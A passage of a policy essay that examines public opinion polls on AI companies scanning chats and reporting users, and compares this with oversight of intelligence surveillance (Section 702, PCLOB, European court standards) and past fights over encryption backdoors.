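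The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for oversight persists when the wording changes, because it ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Some of those questions described different policies, so the range reflects differences in policy as well as wording. The fairest comparison is between two questions about a formal review before release. Support was 65% when respondents could only support or oppose the review, and 68% when they chose between a review like the one for new drugs and lighter oversight. Public opinion seems fairly stable on that policy, at least.

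Support for a policy can depend on the alternative a poll offers. When the alternative was to allow data centres without any AI rules, 57% of respondents wanted to ban new ones from their community. That fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules. A poll on chat scanning could produce a similar shift. People who would choose police reporting over doing nothing might prefer a chatbot that interrupts a violent conversation and offers the user a crisis line.

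### Canadian polls on reporting users

Canadian pollsters asked about police reporting soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In March 2026 the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit polling organisation, surveyed 4,005 adults. It asked whether companies like OpenAI should be "legally required to report" users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) gives the answers:

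| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "Yes, even if it's potentially illegal" | 32% |
| "Yes, if it's illegal" | 45% |
| "No, not at all" | 9% |
| Not sure or can't say | 15% |

The Canadian business news site The Logic asked its subscribers a simpler question, whether they supported requiring chatbot companies to "report suspected violence". 77% said yes, 10% said no and 13% were unsure (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). The article describes this as support for reporting "suspected imminent violence", but the question printed with the results does not include "imminent". OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter depended on whether violence seemed imminent.

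A politician could thus claim that a third of Canadians want chatbot companies to report users, or that three-quarters do. The first claim leaves out the 45% who wanted a narrower duty. Adding the two groups in the Angus Reid survey gives 77%, which matches The Logic's result only by coincidence. The Logic's respondents were subscribers to a business publication who chose to answer, so they do not represent Canadians as a whole. The extra answer option in the Angus Reid survey is more informative than either total because it shows that most supporters of a duty to report chose the narrower one.

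Even the narrower duty, limited to illegal activity, could be read in several ways. Discussing a crime is usually legal, so a company would have to decide whether the message itself broke the law. The shooter's messages about gun violence may not have, so the duty might not have covered them. Some respondents probably chose that answer believing that it would. The question also covered everything from drug use to murder. Someone who wanted companies to report any hint of a massacre but leave drug users alone could not express that view with either "yes" answer.

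Only 17% of men under 35 wanted companies to report potentially illegal activity, compared with 46% of women aged 55 and over. If young men are more likely than older women to be flagged, a national average may hide strong opposition among the people most affected.

Neither question mentioned how many innocent people a company might report. Support might fall if pollsters added "even if most of the people reported turned out to be harmless", and rise if they added "after trained staff had reviewed the messages". Both additions could be accurate, depending on the company's standard for reporting. People who support a duty to report may also distrust the companies that would carry it out. Fewer than 1% of The Logic's respondents "greatly" trusted large technology and social media companies to protect their personal information.

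### Agreement bias and opinions formed on the spot

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists this tendency, called agreement or acquiescence bias, among the known limitations of surveys. Suppose 20% of respondents agree with everything, and the other 80% have real opinions, with 60% of them favouring chat scanning and 40% opposing it. Then 68% of all respondents would agree that chat scanning should be allowed, and 52% would agree that it should not be allowed.

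Agree that companies should scan chats: 20% + (60% of 80%) = 68%

Agree that companies should not scan chats: 20% + (40% of 80%) = 52%

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a poll gives them, so a campaigner on either side could announce a majority. Researchers can reduce this agreement bias by asking about both a statement and its opposite. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate both "I support" and "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and reversed the second score before averaging. It did not do this for a proposed global ban on data centres large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans, so agreement bias may have inflated support for the ban.

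Agreement bias may also have raised the AI Policy Institute's figure for an off switch. The survey's three agree-or-disagree statements about controlling AI received 82% to 86% support, more than any of its other policy questions. But those statements also came without counterarguments, and few people would object to being able to turn off a dangerous machine, so the size of the bias is unknown.

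Some people form an opinion only when they are asked for one. In Pew Research Center's survey on Apple, 24% had heard nothing about the court order, but only 11% declined to take a side, so at least half of those who had heard nothing still gave an opinion.

The political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer survey questions using whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so answers that change with the wording are not necessarily random. Someone who has never thought about phone encryption may still have feelings about terrorists, hackers and the FBI, and the pollster's words bring some of those feelings to mind. Most people probably know even less about compute clusters than they did about phone encryption when a dispute over it was leading the news. Their answers may reflect their feelings about AI or government more than their views on the measure itself.

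### Concern about AI is not consent to monitoring

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). That share has hardly changed since 2023. In September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

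Chat logging and identity checks do little about many of these worries. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and scanning conversations for threats would not prevent that. Other people fear that companies will misuse their conversations, so they have no reason to welcome more logging. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 39% had no trust at all in large AI companies to protect their data, and 48% had none in the US government, according to 9to5Mac.

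One poll gives reason to doubt that everyone who expects AI to cause human extinction would accept scanned chats or passport checks to prevent it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses the poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's title goes too far, since a person can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it.

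General support for AI regulation is a poor guide to whether people accept monitoring. Global News' *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say* reports broad agreement that governments should act. Some of that 85% may want rules that limit how much information AI companies collect, which would conflict with requiring those companies to monitor users more closely.

### A survey that would test durability

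No published survey experiment appears to have varied descriptions of compute monitoring, threat scanning or identity checks by AI companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied who would write AI rules and for what purpose. None of the scenarios that Tran and colleagues tested described software finding a threat and the company calling the police. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of high-quality studies that track public attitudes to AI over time.

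A suitable experiment could follow the same people through four steps:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample and ask half of it a short question, such as whether AI companies should scan chats for plans to commit violence.
2. The other half first reads about the costs and the best arguments on each side. The text explains that software would check every conversation, that employees would read some of them and that many of those flagged would be innocent. It argues that scanning might prevent a shooting, but also that people in distress might stop asking for help.
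3. A month later, a randomly chosen half of each group reads a news report about misuse or a leak. The rest read an unrelated report. Everyone answers the original question again.
4. Researchers ask everyone again six months later, and once more after a change of government.

The report in the third step should describe a real event, such as the exposure of ChatGPT conversations through Google in 2025. If researchers invented a scandal, they would have to tell participants the truth afterwards, which would spoil the six-month follow-up. Participants who read the unrelated report would show how much opinion had changed for other reasons.

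The following invented results show why the first approval figure can mislead.

| What people read at the start | Approval at first | Approval after news of misuse | Share of supporters who remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 70% | 45% | 64% |
| Costs and arguments | 55% | 50% | 91% |

The last column assumes that no opponents became supporters. The short question produces a higher initial figure, but 55% would better predict how many people still accept the scheme after a scandal. In a real poll, both groups might lose the same share of supporters. Explaining the drawbacks would then make people's initial answers better informed but would not make their acceptance more durable.

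With approval near 50%, such a study would need about 1,600 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. It would be harder to detect whether the news lowers approval more in one half of the sample than in the other, because that comparison involves all four groups. With 6,400 people in total, the two declines would have to differ by about seven points for the same chance of detection. Researchers would also need to recruit extra people because some would drop out.

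The survey should also measure behaviour, because chatbot use kept growing after leaks even as users became more sensitive about privacy. Researchers could compensate participants with a month's subscription to their choice of a stronger chatbot that logs conversations or a weaker one that doesn't. Changes in those choices after news of misuse would show whether people were willing to accept a weaker chatbot to avoid monitoring.

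The last round would also test acceptance after a change of government. Researchers cannot assign election results at random, but they can compare people whose party lost with people whose party won. They should ask separately whether people approve of the monitoring and whether they think those in charge have the right to do it. If Weber was right that faith in an order stabilises it, supporters of the monitoring who believe in that right should be less likely to change their minds when the other party takes power.

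## Oversight bodies and legal limits

People who wonder whether a government or company has the right to monitor them may also want to know who oversees the monitoring. Oversight bodies can approve monitoring before it starts, inspect it while it runs, review it afterwards, help people it has wronged and publish figures about it. Legislators can also set a date on which the monitoring ends unless they renew it. Most experience with these methods comes from intelligence agencies.

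### Approval beforehand

A judge who has to approve a search can stop it before it harms anyone. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had this job since 1978. Normally the government must show the court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or works for one.

In 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set up a looser procedure for monitoring foreigners abroad. Agencies could obtain their calls, emails and other internet communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that officials instead sent the court a certification with their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The court could approve the certification for up to a year or order changes. The program had an estimated 349,823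 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Judges can also make mistakes when they hear only one side. From 2006 the court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a different law. In 2015, two years after Snowden exposed the programme, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. Outside advisers, who can argue against the government, must now take part in every yearly Section 702 certification, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

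Britain's most intrusive warrants need approval from a minister and then from a judge working under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. In the Netherlands, a three-member committee called the TIB checks the minister's permission before the intelligence services can hack a device or tap a cable. The services complained that this was too slow against hackers who keep changing servers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the checks to another body, the CTIVD, which supervises operations while they run. One TIB member, the software developer Bert Hubert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan.

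### Inspection during the monitoring

Inspectors can discover that an agency is breaking rules a judge assumed it would follow, but they depend heavily on what the agency shows them. In 2019 Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner about serious problems with how it stored and deleted data collected under warrants. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some of this data unlawfully since late 2014. People inside MI5 had known of the risks for years, while ministers and judges kept approving warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked.

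American auditors have concentrated on how the FBI searches data collected under Section 702. The targets are foreigners, but some of them write to Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, but 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Every search now goes through one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. According to PCLOB's staff, 98.5% of the searches between April and November 2024 followed the rules. At that rate, about 110 of the searches in 2025 would have broken them.

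The staff think the reforms have deterred unnecessary searches. But the government also cited paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment, so agents may be skipping useful searches too. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. A government would be most tempted to misuse searches of this kind, though the figures do not show whether any were improper.

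### Review and redress afterwards

A later review can assess whether monitoring was worthwhile. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year, when the underlying law was due to expire. But the review came eight years after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the programme, which the public had learned of only through a leak.

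Reviews by ordinary courts can take even longer. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident, on terrorism charges in 2011. In February 2025 a federal court held that the government normally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American or a US resident like him. It was the first court to reach that conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case went back to an appeals court. The ruling did not help Hasbajrami much, because the judge let prosecutors keep the evidence, finding that agents had acted in good faith.

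Hasbajrami could challenge the surveillance because the government had prosecuted him and eventually told him about it. Most people who are monitored never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government had collected, or was about to collect, their messages.

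Britain and the Netherlands have made it easier to complain about surveillance. Anyone can go to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proof that they were watched, though people who lose do not learn whether they were. The Dutch oversight body CTIVD can make binding decisions on complaints. In 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the intelligence services to destroy five bulk datasets on millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to the services. Bits of Freedom did not have to identify a wronged individual. A similar rule would help chatbot users who can't tell whether a company has flagged them.

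Published statistics help people outside the system notice changes, such as the fall in FBI searches. US intelligence agencies publish theirs every year in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). But the agencies decide what they can count. For years, members of Congress asked how many Americans' communications the agencies collected under Section 702, and officials answered that they could not produce a reliable estimate.

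### Section 702 after its expiry date

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 but added stricter rules for FBI searches to the law. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continued.

A transitional clause keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire. The court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours stricter limits, so the agencies can keep collecting data until March 2027. Companies must still hand it over. After that, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

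A change in leadership contributed to the lapse. In the spring, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a short time. Democratic support for the law then collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Many legislators who had been willing to give these powers to one set of officials did not want to give the same powers to another. Their objection came too late to affect the data already collected.

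Some of that support has returned. By November the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took office. Supporters can point out that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information from it. That figure shows that officials find Section 702 useful, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the program has prevented.

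One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objected that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law if supporters of the renewal waited. On November 18 it was still unclear whether the defence bill would include the renewal. Legislators have much less chance to reject surveillance when they vote on it as part of a defence bill, even if the renewal sets a new expiry date.

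The main dispute in Congress over Section 702 is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a requirement would not protect foreigners. A foreign user's chats are stored on an American company's servers, much like the emails and cloud files that Section 702 already covers, so the agencies may be able to demand them too.

A law on AI monitoring could avoid this problem by requiring the monitoring itself to stop on the expiry date. It would also need rules for handling the stored data, because old chat logs remain sensitive after logging stops.

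### A board with one member

PCLOB is supposed to have five members, with no more than three from one party. President Trump fired its three Democrats within days of taking office in January 2025. One seat was already vacant, so only the Republican Beth Williams remained, and the board lost the three-member quorum it needs.

A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that firing two of the Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was illegal (Nextgov, 2025, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*). In July, a federal appeals court kept them off the board while the case continued (D.C. Circuit, 2025). They had argued that the board could not do its job without them, but the court did not consider that enough. It later paused the appeal to wait for the Supreme Court (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy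 and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). In mid-November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to protect the board, but the Supreme Court's ruling makes that harder.

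The staff have continued to publish. Their April report on Section 702 called it one of the country's most valuable tools for foreign intelligence, but no board with a quorum voted on it. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said the report "should not be taken seriously". In 2023, a majority of the full board had recommended that a court approve FBI searches for Americans, over Williams's objection.

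Hamadanchy's dismissal goes too far. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general also found that the FBI was following the search rules better. PCLOB's *Events and Press* reports that the staff have criticised the FBI too, finding that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". But Williams wrote an opinion article urging Congress to renew Section 702, and no Democratic member remains to publish a dissent. Williams cannot stay indefinitely, because members may serve for at most a year after their terms end. The board will eventually have no members unless the president and Senate appoint others.

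People who accepted surveillance partly because this board existed now have less reason to accept it. An AI oversight body would have the same weakness if a new president could dismiss all its members. Dividing oversight among courts, legislators and inspectors would make it harder to disable all of it at once.

### What Europe requires of bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights has set minimum standards for surveillance that no single government can lower. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch and others went to the court after Snowden revealed that Britain was intercepting internet traffic in bulk. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence.

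A state that interferes with this right must meet tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The interference must have a basis in law, and the law must be public and clear enough for people to foresee when it might affect them. The interference must also meet a real need connected to an aim such as national security or preventing crime, and go no further than that aim justifies.

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted that bulk interception can pass these tests. It gave states wide freedom to decide whether they need it but less freedom in how they run it. The intrusion, the court reasoned, grows as the agency moves from collecting messages to searching them with selectors (such as an email address), having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. An independent body must authorise the interception at the start, and the law must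 clearly define:

1. the grounds on which the state may authorise bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which it may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for sharing it;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must erase the material;
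7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and its powers to deal with breaches;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with breaches.

Britain's old system violated Article 8 partly because a minister authorised the warrants without independent approval. The warrant applications also did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. Britain had introduced approval by judges before the judgment.

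One of the judges, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling opened the way for mass surveillance in Europe. The majority did make it easier for a state to defend monitoring everyone if its rules were good enough. But a complete ban might have had little effect on agencies that already worked in secret. The court's list gives judges and inspectors specific points to check.

### The same tests for AI conversations

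A European country might require chatbot companies to scan conversations for plans to kill people. The man who wrote about taking revenge on his brother-in-law would then have a claim under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights as soon as a company stored his message to comply with the law. The intrusion would be more serious if an employee read the message, and more serious still if the police received it.

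This law could pass the test of legality if it described what the software looked for and what happened after it flagged someone. A duty to take "reasonable steps" against misuse would probably be too vague. Necessity would be harder to show, because no company has published evidence of how many killings its scanning prevents. To judge proportionality, a court would have to consider how many innocent people the software flagged. The court might be stricter than in *Big Brother Watch*, which mainly concerned foreign intelligence, because this scheme would cover everyone's conversations within the country.

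An email address stays the same after a judge approves it, but a classifier that interprets conversations may flag different people each time the company retrains it. The authorising body would therefore need to approve the kinds of threat the classifier looks for and an acceptable error rate, and retest the classifier after major updates.

A company that scans chats under its own terms does not have to pass these tests, because the Convention binds states. States must still protect people from intrusion by companies and other private parties. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him, because Romania's courts had not properly examined whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be or whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method.

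The table compares the eight requirements with what OpenAI and Anthropic do under their own terms.

| The court's requirement | Monitoring under a company's terms |
|---|---|
| Grounds | Published in usage policies, which the company can rewrite |
| Circumstances | Software can check anyone's chats; the triggers for human reading are public only in outline |
| Authorisation | The company authorises itself |
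| Selection, examination and use | Internal rules, public only in outline |
| Sharing | A published standard for reports to the police, but no limits on what the police do next |
| Duration, storage and erasure | Storage periods for some data, but no end date for the scanning |
| Independent supervision | None designed for this purpose |
| Independent review afterwards | None designed for this purpose, though users may be able to sue or complain to a privacy regulator |

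A company could meet several of these requirements by publishing more detailed rules, but it would need an outside body for independent authorisation, supervision or review.

An AI company could pay outsiders to do some of the oversight work, as Meta does with its Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts. That would not fix the lack of legitimacy that Abiri sees in private rule-making. A similar panel for chatbots would also receive few appeals about police reports, because users may not know that a company has reported them, whereas they usually know when a platform has removed their post. The panel would have to choose cases from the company's files, including conversations that reviewers had decided not to report.

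### Who oversees AI companies now

No public body appears to have the specific job of supervising how AI companies scan conversations and report users. Data protection authorities come closest. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, showing that a regulator can act quickly against a company based abroad. It complained, among other things, that OpenAI did not check users' ages, so a privacy regulator may also demand more monitoring. Canada's privacy regulators could not inspect OpenAI's systems, and the commission proposed in Bill C-34 does not exist yet.

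In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, for example by breaking a privacy promise. This gives users little protection if the terms of service openly allow the company to read their chats. The Supreme Court case on presidential firings also concerned an FTC commissioner, so the president can now replace the people who decide which companies to investigate.

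### Whether people reward oversight

Support for surveillance rose by 12 points when Pew's interviewers mentioned court approval, but trust in supervision had no significant effect in the Dutch experiment. Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Pew compared people who heard about a court with people who did not. The Dutch researchers told everyone that regulators supervised the intelligence service, then compared people by how much they trusted that supervision.

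People may care whether anyone checks the monitoring but pay little attention to how well it is checked. Airline passengers, similarly, want someone to inspect the planes, but few know whether the inspectors are any good. If people treat surveillance the same way, a government can gain support by announcing an oversight body and lose little of it by underfunding that body. That support may not survive a scandal, because people will learn about the misuse and the weak oversight at the same time.

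Public consent may also depend on who the overseer is. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. The paper concludes that policymakers are likely to meet little resistance in principle. But the question was about monitoring AI systems and did not mention that this might involve reading users' conversations.

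Respondents also chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" these systems, and the most common single answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another option, more than half picked a public-private or a multinational partnership over the US government or private firms acting alone. These answers are only indirect evidence about oversight, because someone might trust a partnership to run an AI system but prefer a court to supervise its monitoring.

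For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational body over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, while the odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. The present system fits these preferences poorly, because private firms do most of the monitoring. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but some who chose it may have distrusted every option.

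In June 2026 the Angus Reid Institute found that three-quarters of Canadians also doubted that any government could keep up with AI. In its March poll, 77% wanted AI companies to be legally required to report at least some users. If both figures are right and opinions changed little between the polls, at least half of Canadians want such a requirement but doubt that governments can keep up with AI.

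## Resistance to government access to encrypted messages

Some messaging services encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which means the services cannot give the police readable messages even when a judge authorises it. Governments have tried for more than thirty years to regain access. Engineers, companies and legislators have resisted these attempts more strongly than anyone has yet resisted AI monitoring.

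### Why an extra key is dangerous

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. WhatsApp, for example, delivers the scrambled text but cannot read it, so it cannot give the police the message's contents. It can still see who wrote to whom and when.

Engineers call a means for authorities to read encrypted messages "exceptional access". In the simplest design, each phone would attach a copy of the message's key that only a government agency could unlock. The agency, or anyone who stole a copy of its master key, could then decrypt every message on the service. If the master key were split between two agencies, a thief would have to steal both parts, but the other weaknesses would remain.

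Modern messaging apps delete each key soon after using it, so a spy who recorded encrypted messages last year and steals a phone today still cannot read those messages. A master key would undo this protection, because it would have to work for as long as the police might want the messages. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and 13 colleagues (2015) warned that the complexity of adding access to millions of apps would probably create security flaws that are hard to detect. They also asked who would govern a worldwide system. A company that builds access for Britain will find it harder to tell China that access is impossible.

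Attackers have already misused systems built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a design that needs no master key. The company would secretly add the police to a conversation as an extra participant, leaving the encryption intact. But the app would have to hide the extra participant from its users, and a hacker or dishonest employee who controlled that function could join any conversation too.

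### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while keeping them open to wiretaps. The administration feared that criminals would otherwise buy phones that the police could not tap. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it, which police with legal authority could collect. Phone makers did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip the standard.

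Civil liberties groups objected to the Clipper chip, as did technology firms that expected few foreigners to buy a phone that American agencies could tap. Cryptographers distrusted the chip because its encryption method was secret. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed it after interviewers described it to them.

That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut out the police. Each chip sent a block of data from which the police could recover the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could try random blocks until a fake one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average.

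Few people bought the phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996. It then proposed that private firms store the keys, and it restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000. In 1994, Congress passed a law requiring phone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps. In 2024, hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into several of these companies and reportedly reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps.

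### The FBI's order to Apple, 2016

The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, but it did not have the passcode. In February 2016, Apple resisted a court order to write software that would turn off the phone's defences against guessing. With those defences off, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 15 minutes.

The FBI said it wanted Apple's help to open one phone. Apple replied that software made to open that phone could open others, and Manhattan's district attorney said his office had 175 iPhones it could not unlock. Other large technology companies and many security researchers supported Apple. Polls on the dispute gave conflicting results. A judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case.

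The FBI dropped the case in March after paying an outside firm to break into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau had gone to court before exhausting its own options. The government renewed its demand in January 2020, when Attorney General William Barr asked Apple to help open the phones of a gunman who had killed three people at a naval base in Florida. The FBI again got in without Apple's help.

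### Apple's plan to scan photos, 2021 to 2022

In August 2021 Apple proposed its own system for detecting child abuse images. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, an iPhone would convert it into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of known child abuse images. This is called client-side scanning because the check happens on the user's device. Apple would be able to view an account's matching photos only after about 30 matches.

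The 30-match threshold dealt well with random errors. Suppose an innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, and a user has 10,000 photos. The chance of at least one false match is about 1%, or 10 million people out of a billion. The chance of two or more is about one in 20,000, or 50,000 people. The chance of 30 or more is practically zero if the errors are independent. They may not be, since someone might take 30 almost identical photos of the same scene.

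Opponents worried more about what else the phone could search for. Because a hash does not reveal what the original picture shows, users could not tell if a government had added the hash of a protest poster. Apple promised to refuse government requests to add such images and to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. More than 90 civil society groups asked it to drop the plan anyway. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had produced two different images with the same hash.

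Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. On the day it abandoned the plan, it announced that users could apply end-to-end encryption to most of their iCloud data, including backups. No court or legislature had forced Apple to drop the plan. In 2024, victims of child abuse sued Apple for failing to carry it out.

### The EU's "chat control"

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to search for child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Phones would have had to scan messages before encrypting them. Critics called the proposal "chat control".

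Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, recounts that the European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages and that the member states did too after years of negotiation. In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter against a narrower draft, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. That autumn, citizens used a campaign website to flood politicians with emails. Germany's government then opposed scanning people who were not under suspicion, and a planned vote did not take place. In November 2025, the member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which large technology companies broadly welcomed, Euronews (2025) reported.

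The argument then moved to voluntary scanning. Since 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law had let companies search unencrypted messages. Parliament voted against extending it in March 2026, and it lapsed in April. But Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, brought the measure back, and in July Parliament revived the exemption until April 2028, with 276 members opposed. Bertuzzi and Genovese (2026) explain in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* that a late amendment excluded end-to-end encrypted services. Some of the lawmakers behind the amendment hoped that governments would reject the whole text over this, but 25 governments voted in favour and one against.

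The April deadline seems to have interrupted some of the monitoring, unlike the expiry of Section 702 in June. In a statement printed in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France said it had approved the text so that alerts could resume. It also expressed "serious concern" about the exclusion of encrypted messages and said the issue was still open for the permanent law.

EU negotiators hope to finish the Chat Control law on December 8, 2026. In late November they had provisionally left encrypted content out of it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which chairs the talks among governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports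 that the German Bar Association fears this would permit client-side scanning. Parliament's negotiators instead want compulsory searches, but only of suspects and with a judge's approval. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a new letter of protest, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

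### Britain's secret order

British law lets the government order a technology company to keep its services accessible to investigators. These orders are called technical capability notices, and companies may not disclose them. In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, the encryption Apple had announced on the day it gave up photo scanning. Apple does not hold the keys to data protected in this way, so it cannot open the data even in response to a lawful request. The order affects messages too, because a backup can contain a readable copy of a conversation that was encrypted when it was sent.

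Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own challenge, described in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The government argued that even the existence of Apple's case had to stay secret, but the tribunal disagreed in April 2025.

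The most effective pressure came from the US government, whose objections led Britain to exempt Americans from the order. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. Britain issued a new order the following month, according to press reports summarised by the tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the new order covered only British users.

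Apple began a second challenge in July 2026. On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", ending almost two years of official silence. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, the tribunal found that adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they could not already find elsewhere. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful. A hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

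The secrecy also troubled people sympathetic to surveillance. Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, said in 2025 that the agencies needed more transparency to protect their "license to operate". The officials behind the 2018 proposal had thought the details of any access scheme would probably become public anyway. British voters still cannot read the order, so they cannot tell what their government has demanded.

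### What encryption hides

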